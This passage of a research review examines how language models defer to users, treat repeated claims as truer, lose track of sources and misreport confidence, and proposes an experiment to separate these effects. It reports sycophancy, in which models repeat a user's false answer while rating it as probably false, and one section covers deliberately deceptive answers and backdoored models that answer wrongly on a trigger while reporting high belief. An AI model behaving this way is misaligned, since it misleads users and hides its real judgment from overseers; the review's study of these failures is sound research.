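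A false claim can also lose much of its influence while it is still in the prompt. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had accepted the user's false claim in all five wordings. They left the claim in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user intervened. The model returned to the correct answer in 79% of these cases on math problems, but in only 31% on pathology images.

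Claimed expertise mattered less in an earlier experiment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with about 7 billion parameters each in *When Truth Is Overridden*. When the user said they believed a randomly chosen wrong option, the models picked it 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) were not chat models, so they may have been continuing a pattern in the text rather than deferring to the user.

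The choice of pronoun had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues compared "I believe" with "they believe", where "they" referred to an equally qualified third person. All seven models agreed more with the first-person wording, by 13.6% on average. Both versions named the wrong option, so the difference comes from who held the belief. This fits the finding that newer models follow a user's unsupported opinion more often than a friend's.

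### Supplying an answer without objecting

Users who push back often both object to the model's answer and supply another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. After a model answered a short factual question, the user asked again, agreed, objected without offering an alternative, or supplied an answer with or without saying that the model was wrong.

Models corrected at least four times as many errors when the user supplied the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed. This held for every combination of model and question set in the main comparison. Models also gave up many correct answers when the user supplied a plausible false one. When the user only objected, they abandoned some correct answers but rarely arrived at the right answer after a wrong one. When Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B corrected themselves, they usually copied the user's answer word for word.

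However, a model can copy an answer without believing it. Tran also measured P(True), here the probability Qwen2.5-7B gave that its current answer was true. When a user's false answer had replaced a correct one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Since P(True) can't exceed 1, its average after the switch was at most 0.15. The model was giving the user's answer while rating it as probably false. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would have concluded that the user had persuaded the model.

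The other measures gave different results. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the average probability of the tokens in its answers often rose.

Tran also trained a probe to distinguish right from wrong first answers. When the user simply asked again and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer, the unchanged probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. This looks like part of a familiarity effect, because a signal associated with correctness increased without new evidence. But P(True) barely moved when the user asked again, so there is no sign that the signal affected whether the model judged the answer true. The probe result held up on new questions only in Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B and none from four other models.

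### Where the opinion enters the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. They selected science questions that three open models answered correctly alone but wrongly after the user endorsed a wrong option. They then ran each question with the opinion, replaced part of the model's activity with the activity from the run without it, and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

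recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, the recovery is 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacements began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12 of 32, but the model didn't settle on an answer until layer 17. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion. The model then chose a different letter because the letters had changed, and replacements had an effect only from layer 17. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the user's opinion. Switching off a small set of heads in those layers removed most of the agreement with the user and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly unchanged. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

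Chen and colleagues then compared the ten most influential early heads across several kinds of pressure:

| Kind of pressure | Top ten heads shared with the original test | Correlation of head effects |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a question with no listed options | 8 | 0.85 |
| Opinion after the model's first answer | 8 | 0.73 |
| Opinion that describes the answer without naming it | 8 | 0.86 |
| "Are you sure?" with no alternative | 4 | 0.27 |

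The third row matters most for familiarity. There, the user describes the answer without naming it, for example by referring to hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element, which makes up most of the stars. The same heads responded even though the description shared no words with the answer, and they scored low on tests for induction heads, which copy patterns. These heads evidently respond to what the user means, even when the user doesn't repeat the answer's wording. The description could still make the idea of hydrogen more familiar, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that mentioned hydrogen without endorsing it.

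When the user only asked "Are you sure?", several of the attention heads involved carried the original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. A model can therefore abandon a correct answer even when the context contains no rival claim that could have become familiar.

Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 of a model's billions of weights whose removal should reduce agreement with users, and set them to zero. They then measured how much users' claims still shifted the model toward the claimed answer, including when the claim was correct and the model had first answered wrongly. The figures are average changes in the log-odds of the claimed answer.

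| Model and claim | User, before | User, after | Reliable source, before | Reliable source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, wrong claim | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct claim | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong claim | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct claim | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Removing the 1,000 selected weights weakened sycophancy, but it also made useful corrections less effective. Llama's response to a reliable source with the right answer fell by more than half. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

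The altered models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before, so the removal probably did not damage their general ability to use earlier text. It seems to have weakened something more specific to claims about the answer.

### Repeating a claim over a conversation

Models can give in more often when a user presses a claim over several turns. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, models gave in to users who offered no evidence in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. Citing several fake sources raised the single-turn rate to 3.08% but lowered the multi-turn rate to 5.67%. If models gave in over several turns because the claim seemed better supported, the fake sources should have raised the multi-turn rate too. Perhaps they lowered it by giving the models something specific to dispute.

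Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models over four rounds of persuasion on yes-or-no questions. In one of the four approaches, the user only repeated the same false claim, writing "I believe" before it each time. The other three began with the claim and added logical, emotional or authority-based arguments. After each round, the researchers asked the question separately and kept the model's answer out of the conversation, so it couldn't influence later answers.

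GPT-4o-mini kept a correct answer under persuasion on 84% of general-knowledge questions, averaged over the four approaches. Llama-3.2-3B did so on 4.3%, and 82.5% of its changes of answer came in the first round. Repetition could hardly have caused those changes, since the user had made the claim only once.

In a second version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Among those that eventually changed their answers, confidence started at about 4.2 and fell round by round before the change. Asking for a rating lowered average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, while Mistral-7B often became more resistant. Measuring confidence during persuasion may therefore change the behavior a researcher wants to observe.

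Fastowski and Kasneci found in 2024 that confidence can also rise with repetition. False information made models up to 56.6% more uncertain when it led them to a wrong answer, but repeating the same falsehood reduced their uncertainty by as much as 52.8% relative to their answers without it. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding, because they tracked confidence in the original answer as it weakened, while Fastowski and Kasneci measured certainty in the answer that replaced it. A model could become less sure of the truth, change its answer and then become more certain of the falsehood. However, Fastowski and Kasneci based their measures on token probabilities, which repetition can raise without any change in belief.

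*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied longer exposure. Models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds, or faced ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In separate tests, they read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own online research. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

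| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The reading results show that a model's position can change without a user pressing for agreement. But the texts argued for political views, so they gave the model reasons as well as exposure. The larger shifts in debate and persuasion can't be attributed to social pressure alone, because those tests used different questions. Some of the changes in every column may also be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

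GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while the actions they chose in related tasks kept changing as the conversation grew longer. People's ratings of how true a claim is also rise most with the first repetition. This similarity is weak evidence for a shared cause, since persuaders may make their best arguments early.

### Familiarity, insistence and evidence

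When a user repeats a claim, its words become more predictable, but the user also seems more determined to have the model agree. The repetition may also be evidence that the claim is true. Suppose that after a model contradicts them, 80% of users who are right repeat their claim, and so do 40% of users who are wrong. A repetition then doubles the odds that the claim is true, so a model that gave it a 20% chance should raise that to 33%. If the users who repeat it once would keep insisting whether or not they were right, a third or fourth repetition adds no further evidence. Nobody seems to have measured these rates, so it is hard to say how large a change in the model's confidence would be too large.

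A user's wish that an answer were true is a useful comparison because it mentions the answer without giving a reason to believe it. Shapira and colleagues included sentences such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by a wrong option. Under this kind of pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 57.7% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 73.6%, compared with 57.4% and 51.3% when the user stated an ordinary opinion. These rates also include prompts in which the user only cast doubt on the right answer. The results are some evidence against the view that models respond mainly to apparent evidence, but familiarity and a tendency to please both remain possible explanations.

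A system prompt warning against deference to the user cut Llama's rate under this pressure to 4.3%, even though the wished-for option was still in the context. This suggests that deference, rather than familiarity, caused the effect. But people also discount familiarity when they notice its source, so a warning could suppress either one. The same prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57% to 36%, so it did more than remove sycophancy. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate under pressure only to 41.8%.

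A user who doubts an answer also mentions it. When users said they didn't think the correct option was right, its log-odds fell by 3.3 in Llama and 14.1 in Qwen. Any boost from the mention was much too small to offset the effect of the doubt.

None of these experiments isolates familiarity. Several hold the number of mentions fixed and change the speaker or the wording, which shows that source and phrasing matter. A test of familiarity would instead add mentions that nobody endorses. Huang and colleagues' repetition condition comes closest to varying exposure over a conversation, but each message still endorses the claim by beginning with "I believe", and their main results average this condition with the three kinds of argument. Bouleimen and colleagues repeated tweets instead of using a persuader, though a model could still take a tweet's popularity as evidence.

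## Source memory, stated confidence and honesty

A model can discount a claim's familiarity only if it can identify where the claim came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could distinguish words a user had supplied from words the models had produced. The human version of this ability, which psychologists call reality monitoring, is telling what one perceived from what one imagined.

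In each trial, a model either copied the second word of a pair or was given only the first word and added one of its own. It was then asked to label the second word external (supplied) or internal (its own) and to rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In the first experiment, which had 3,456 trials, this question came almost immediately. The models labeled their own words correctly every time, since those words were only a few lines back. Most of their mistakes about supplied words came after they had copied the word incorrectly, though one of the smaller models was near chance in one condition even when it had copied correctly. Confidence was higher when the models were right.

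The second experiment added a delay by having a model work through 10 or 20 pairs before judging the source of each word. The 4,800 conversations produced 72,000 source judgments, each with a confidence rating. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model after each response whether that response was right.

| Feedback | Supplied words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly |
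|---|---|---|
| No | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Yes | 56.5% | 56.7% |

The first row mostly reflects a preference for the answer "external", although Ranjan and colleagues describe it as an advantage for supplied words. Without feedback, the models gave that answer for 76.3% of supplied words and 61.5% of their own. Most models could barely tell the two kinds apart, but Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception.

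Accuracy also stopped predicting confidence. Within a conversation, right judgments got confidence ratings only 0.001 points higher than wrong ones on average. The average difference is near zero because two small effects cancel out. Right judgments got ratings 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering.

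The study doesn't establish why the models failed. The researchers kept the default context length of Ollama, the program that ran the models, and that default has often been only a few thousand tokens. If some conversations were longer, Ollama would have dropped the earliest pairs, and the models could only have guessed. If every conversation fit, the models failed to use words that were still in the context window.

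### Familiarity without a source

People who notice why a word feels familiar tend to discount the feeling. A model that can no longer identify a claim's source has no basis for this correction, so it could more easily treat the claim's familiarity as a sign of truth. Ranjan and colleagues did not test this last step, because they did not ask the models whether anything was true. Even knowing the source may not be enough to correct for familiarity. The false-fame volunteers knew that their list was uninformative, and Schuster's models preferred a duplicated social media table even though each copy named its author.

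A model that mistakes its own words for the user's could also count a guess twice. Suppose it guesses with 65% confidence that Osorno is in Chile, and later attributes the guess to the user. This misattribution is its only error, but if it assumes that users are three times as likely to state a true claim as a false one, Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 85%.

The models were slightly more confident about the source of a word when they had rated the pair as closely related. Each extra point of relatedness, on a 100-point scale, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1%. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that fluency, or ease of processing, inflated the models' confidence, but they did not measure predictability.

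When models exchange internal states instead of text, a model can recall information correctly without keeping track of its source. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of a model so that the receiver could read the sender's key-value cache, the stored results that attention heads use to look back at earlier tokens. Each copy had a different priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability, and only the sender's instructions mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver always gave the right surcharge. But when Xu asked the receiver which priority it had started with, it named the sender's in 49% of answers, about the rate expected if it ignored whose priority was whose. This happened in both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

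Neither model made this mistake when the sender's reasoning arrived as a signed text message. Placing the sender's cache before the receiver's own context, instead of over the same positions, reduced the errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. Ordinary chats are closer to the signed message, because markers show who wrote each turn, but the linked copies show that a model can use a fact from its context without keeping track of whose it was.

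An observer may not be able to identify the source either. If a document in the prompt was also in the training data, a model can give the same answer by reading it or by remembering it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, report that a model's activations show whether it had trained on a passage, even when its output does not. However, this signal may partly reflect the age of the text. They compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after early 2018, and the models they tested date from 2024 and had probably trained on much of both.

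### Confidence and the decision to answer

Inflated confidence matters most if it changes what a model does, for example by making it answer when it should abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with the added option of abstaining. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

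GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Each ten-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. If confidence from an irrelevant exposure works the same way, the rise from 65% to 80% in the spelling-list example would lower a model's chance of abstaining by about 18 points.

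The researchers then changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B by adding a direction to its activations. They report how often the model abstained and how accurate its answers were, which together give the share of all questions with each outcome:

| Outcome | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
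| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |

When the researchers raised the model's confidence, it gave more right answers but also three times as many wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

This causal evidence is weaker than it seems. Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions on which that preference was weaker. The direction therefore includes a preference for answering, and adding it might reduce abstention even if confidence in the answer played no part. A direction taken from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would provide a cleaner test. The predictions from first-round confidence avoid this problem, but they are correlations.

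Stated confidence and token-probability confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other. A rise in either could therefore be a warning that the model will answer too readily.

### Confidence in the answer already given

In some small models, stated confidence seems to depend more on whether the model chose an answer than on whether the answer is right. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured a model's lean toward high confidence as the average raw score for high numbers, such as 90, minus the average for low numbers, such as 10. Then they replaced a wrong answer in the conversation with another one and measured the lean again.

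For example, Qwen2.5-3B had given Henry Feilden's occupation as architect, when he was a politician. The table shows the average change across questions for each kind of replacement. The lean was initially about 10.

| Replacement | Example | Change in lean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
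| Unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

The correct answer lowered confidence about as much as an absurd one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not what it said is correct. But their analysis concentrates on errors for which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, and leaves out those for which it raised confidence. It therefore understates how much stated confidence responds to the truth in general.

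The researchers traced the lean toward high confidence to a small group of components, mostly in the model's middle and later layers. Weakening the influence of ten of them reduced Qwen's expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 on one set of questions. Only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten components for retrieving the answer, so confidence could become inflated without any change in the knowledge behind the answer.

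Familiarity might explain part of this, because a model normally chooses an answer it finds predictable, and the replacements were probably less predictable. If so, seeing "Hickok" earlier could raise the model's stated confidence in that answer. But if confidence depended only on predictability, "board game" should have lowered it much more than "politician" did. The researchers did not vary earlier exposure, so their results can't settle the question.

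### Belief and commitment

A model may also defend an answer that it rates as false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each answer on two scales from 0.05 to 0.95. Belief was how likely the answer was to be correct, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged.

When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give false answers that seemed honest, its average self-ratings in one set of scenarios were 0.44 for commitment and 0.07 for belief. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief stayed near the bottom of the scale. A single question about confidence could have measured either commitment or belief.

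Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, showed a smaller gap between commitment and belief when nobody had asked for a falsehood. Another model read their reasoning and flagged the deceptive answers. Commitment exceeded belief by 0.03 to 0.31 on average in the flagged answers, and was equal to belief or lower in the others. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

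Low belief is a better sign of lying than the gap, which can also appear when a debater honestly says that a false position is easy to defend. When the two models rated the answers in a new conversation without the original instructions, they gave the unrequested deceptive answers average belief ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers.

Training can remove this warning sign. Asad and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor, trained to answer wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their belief in the resulting false answers at 0.84 and 0.87. The models behaved as if they believed these answers, although a self-reported rating can't prove what a model believes.

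### Three ways to overstate a claim

Suppose the spelling list had contained "Osorno is in Peru", and that a model would give this claim a 20% chance in a fresh conversation. Three quite different failures could follow:

| Failure | Internal estimate after the list | What the model says |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere but inflated report | 60% | "60% likely" |
| Report above the internal estimate | 20% | "60% likely" |
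| Agreement with a claim it rates false | 20% | "Yes, it's in Peru" |

Spillover could directly produce the sincere but inflated report. A false document or a backdoor could also lead to it, so the report alone does not reveal the cause.

Spillover could also lead a model to state more confidence than its internal estimate if the exposure raised only the stated number. This is possible because the two kinds of confidence are only weakly correlated, but no one has shown that it happens. Training that rewards a confident tone or an instruction to sound certain could have the same result. A mismatch in a single answer proves little, because the two measures often disagree anyway.

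If a model agrees with a claim but still rates it false, something other than spillover must explain the agreement, because spillover would have raised the rating. The cause could be deference, as when Qwen2.5-7B repeated users' false answers while rating them as probably false, or an instruction to deceive. Repetition might also contribute by making the words easier to copy, but that isn't spillover unless the model also judges the claim more likely to be true.

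Asking again in a new conversation can't separate these failures, because it removes the spelling list along with the rest of the context. A model whose belief had really risen to 60% would go back to 20% and look as if it had been lying. Asad and colleagues avoided this problem by also collecting a belief rating in the original conversation.

### When one model's answer becomes another's context

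A sincere but overconfident report can mislead other models. If one agent becomes too confident after an exposure that provides no evidence, and tells a second agent that Osorno is in Peru, the second agent has a reason to believe it, even though the first agent's assertion is based only on familiarity.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how false claims spread in this way, though their claims began as deliberate lies. They invented 540 claims, such as that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In each run, one agent promoted a claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web, where the promoter and any agent that accepted the claim published articles.

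When the researchers asked about the claims directly, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents' acceptance ranged from 33.7% for Claude Opus 5 in one network to 96.0% for Qwen3-32B in another. Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since an article about a new wristband is decent evidence that the wristband exists. But Qwen models also accepted 82.4% of the claims the researchers designed to be impossible.

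To find out what persuaded the agents, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only some of the sources of information:

| Available to the honest agents | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Direct question only | 4.1% |
| Private notes | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Web search | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The agents with only private notes come closest to exposure without evidence. They met the claim again in every round's question and could carry their thoughts about it forward, but saw no message or article supporting it. Their acceptance was only 2.5 points higher than after a single direct question. This suggests that apparent evidence accounted for most of the rise in acceptance, and familiarity for very little. The comparison could understate the effect of familiarity, because an agent's notes could also remind it that it had rejected the claim, and a choice between accepting, rejecting and being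 uncertain could miss a small rise in belief.

One GPT-5.5 agent was uncertain about the wristband in the first round because only one article mentioned it. In the next round, its search returned three articles that mentioned it, one by the promoter and two by other agents, and it accepted the claim. It seems to have counted the other agents' articles as independent support, even though those agents had access to the same false article. Such relays were not essential, however, since acceptance was still 83.1% when honest Qwen3-8B agents published nothing.

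Removing the promoter after five rounds changed average acceptance by less than one percentage point. The agents continued to find the false articles on the web, so this result does not show that they would have kept the belief without that apparent evidence. A general reminder to think independently reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Adding an article that refuted the claim reduced it to 57.1%, and sending every agent a notice that the claim was false reduced it to 27.8%.

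## Testing for spillover and reducing it

To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experiment has to change how often a claim appears without changing who supports it or how strong the evidence is. Existing repetition experiments nearly do this, but in each of them something other than familiarity may have changed the model's rating. A better design would vary how many times the claim appears, what the text says about it, who supplies it and whether the wording stays the same.

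### A crossed experiment

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred statements that a model is unsure about, half of them true. In each conversation, a program picks some at random, and the user tells the model that they were picked at random, as in the spelling-list example. Each chosen statement appears one, three or nine times. The speaker asserts it, asks whether it is true or labels it false. The speaker is the user, a third party whom the user quotes without comment, or the model itself in an earlier reply. Each appearance either copies the statement exactly or rephrases it ("Osorno is a Chilean city"). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 conditions, plus one for statements that did not appear earlier in the conversation.

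Researchers should test each statement in every condition, using a separate conversation for each, so that differences between conditions can't come from the statements. They should use filler text to make the conversations equally long, because irrelevant text can raise or lower confidence by itself. They should collect each rating in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one rating can't influence the next.

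Tests would benefit from also including mentions that neither assert nor question the claim, such as a request to correct its spelling. Repetition affects people less when they see a claim phrased as a question, so a null result from questions alone would not rule out spillover.

The researcher would record five things:

- a truth rating from 0 to 100
- a rating unrelated to truth, such as how cheerful the statement is (importance won't do, since it can depend on truth)
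- a true-or-false answer with stated confidence, which shows whether the model has become surer that the claim is true or surer that it is false
- the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false"
- the surprisal of the claim's words when they appear in the final question

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its answer probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. Stated confidence that starts near certainty has little room to rise.

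Prompt layout also matters. In the same models, moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two tasks that involved labeling a short text. Rating the truth of one sentence is a similar task, so the final question should have the same layout in every condition.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how, under each explanation, a claim's truth rating should differ from that of a new claim in the same conversation. It covers all nine combinations of status and source, with the three kinds of question sharing a row.

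| What the model saw | Familiarity | Evidence | Deference to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts the claim | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Third party asserts it | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Model asserted it earlier | Rise | Little change | No change |
| Anyone asks about it | Rise | No change | No change |
| User labels it false | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| Third party labels it false | Rise | Fall | No change |
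| Model labeled it false earlier | Rise | Little change | No change |

A general upward drift would raise ratings for new claims as much as for repeated ones, or raise the cheerfulness rating along with the truth rating in all seven rows. A model might also keep its ratings consistent with its earlier replies, which would raise ratings for claims it had asserted and lower them for claims it had labeled false.

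When someone labels a claim false, the label should lower the model's belief in the claim, while familiarity should raise it. The label will probably have the larger effect. Comparing belief after one labeled showing and after nine can help separate the effects of evidence, familiarity and deference to the user. Repeating one source's label adds no evidence, so if the model is responding only to evidence, its belief should fall little further after the first showing. If familiarity also matters, belief should partly recover. If the model is deferring to the user, belief should fall further if the user seems more insistent each time.

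If evidence or deference causes the change, exact copies and paraphrases should have about the same effect, because they mean the same thing. If familiar wording causes it, exact copies should have the larger effect. Paraphrases could still produce some rise because the idea is familiar, as the referential theory would suggest for people.

### A worked comparison

These ratings are invented for illustration. All the repeated claims appeared three times in the same words.

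| Claims | Truth | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 40 |
| User asked about them | 58 | 43 |
| Third party asserted them | 64 | 43 |
| User asserted them | 70 | 43 |

When the user only asked about the claims, the truth score rose by 8 points and the cheerfulness score by 3. Only the 5-point difference might be spillover. The truth score rose another 6 points when a third party asserted the claims, and 6 more when the user asserted them instead. That last increase looks like deference to the user if the two speakers seem equally well informed. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might have attributed all 20 points to familiarity.

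The subtraction isn't quite fair, because truth started at 50 and cheerfulness at 40, and lower ratings have more room to rise. One could correct for this by fitting a line to each scale, as in the Twitter experiment, and comparing the rises at the same starting rating.

The analysis also has to treat the statements and conversations as samples from larger populations. Suppose the 5-point effect varies among statements with a standard deviation of 12. With 100 statements, the standard error when generalizing to other statements is at least 12/√100, or 1.2 points, however many times the researcher runs each one. With 16 statements it is at least 3 points, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from zero. The same applies to conversations, which accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the Twitter experiment. A mixed-effects model can let the effect of exposure differ by both statement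 and conversation.

### Does the fall in surprisal predict the rise?

If predictability causes the rise in judged truth, the claims whose surprisal falls most should gain most, but a simple correlation between the two changes would be misleading. In the earlier invented example, repetition lowered the total surprisal of "Osorno is in Chile" by 10.9 and that of "Osorno is in Peru" by 12.7, because the false version was harder to predict at first. The false version would probably also start with a lower truth rating and so have more room to rise. Its surprisal would then fall further and its rating rise further even if neither change caused the other.

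The regression should therefore include each claim's starting surprisal and rating, and the number of times it was shown. Most of the remaining variation would come from wording, since repeating a sentence exactly makes it much more predictable than paraphrasing it does.

Even a clear relationship would only be a correlation. To test for causation, the researcher could switch off the model's induction heads while leaving the repeated claims in the context. If the claims became less predictable but the rise in judged truth remained, predictability could not be the main cause. If the rise disappeared, the researcher would still have to check that the model could still find and use other information in the conversation.

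### Saying "true" more often

A model that calls more claims true may have become readier to say "true" to anything, or worse at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to study 14 models that can read images. Each model judged whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

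If w is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and r is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(w) − z(r)

c = ½ × [z(w) + z(r)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The table applies the formulas to the average rates.

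| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |

With an explanation, the judges accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and their ability to tell them apart barely changed. When Cai and colleagues calculated the measures for each judge separately, c fell by 0.39 on average, while the small rise in d′ was statistically compatible with zero. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of this change. It fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation, because the additional right answers the judges accepted partly offset the additional wrong ones.

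In the crossed experiment, true claims take the place of right answers, and saying "true" takes the place of accepting an answer. Uninformative repetition should lower c and leave d′ unchanged. Useful context should raise d′, and misleading assertions should lower it. The other ratings are still necessary because c and d′ can't distinguish between repeated claims seeming truer to the model and the model lowering its standard for calling them true. Both changes produce the same answers.

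The explanations gave reasons for the answers, so this was not a test of familiarity, but one control does bear on fluency. The researchers attached an empty explanation that referred to "key visual elements" without mentioning anything in the image. It was the most predictable text in the study, with a perplexity of 32 under the older model GPT-2, compared with 45 to 60 for the plausible explanations. Yet it made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. Predictable text next to an answer was evidently not enough to make the answer seem right, although GPT-2's perplexity may be a poor guide to how predictable the text is to newer models.

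### Warnings and cautious instructions

Cai and colleagues also tried five one-sentence instructions on ten judges that had seen persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. Both worked better than warning the judges that the explanation might bias them. The effects varied a great deal between judges, with the conservative instruction raising Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowering InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

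It is harder to tell whether the instructions reduce the model's acceptance of right answers. The researchers report that acceptance with the instructions was 11% to 12% higher than with no explanation, but the explanations alone had already raised it, so the relevant comparison is with explanations and no instruction. An instruction to be conservative could simply raise c, in which case the model would also reject some right answers that came with good explanations. The researchers tested these instructions against persuasion, not repetition.

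### CogBias and the familiarity family

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes "Familiarity & Fluency" in its benchmark and defines it as the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer. But the benchmark groups this bias into a family called Information Processing, and it scores the whole family by showing a model two answers in both orders and counting how often its choice depends on the order. The test doesn't repeat any statements, so its results don't directly measure the illusory truth effect.

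On the order test, position determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. Telling the models that the order was random and irrelevant made almost no difference. A similar note about the order of options in opinion questions helped a lot, so a warning that works for one bias may fail for a similar one.

The researchers also tried steering Llama and Qwen. They gave the models pairs of instructions about events that are easy to recall. In one version, they told the models that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to how common something is. The other version was meant to encourage the models to rely on it. They subtracted the average difference in activations while the models answered. Ease of recall is close to fluency, but the contrast was weak, because even the encouraging version included the statement that such events often feel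 more likely than they are.

At the best settings, steering reduced order bias by 28.4% on average. Two details make this less impressive:

- In a separate comparison at half that strength, random directions reduced the bias by amounts that did not differ significantly. The benefit may have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing anything related to recall.
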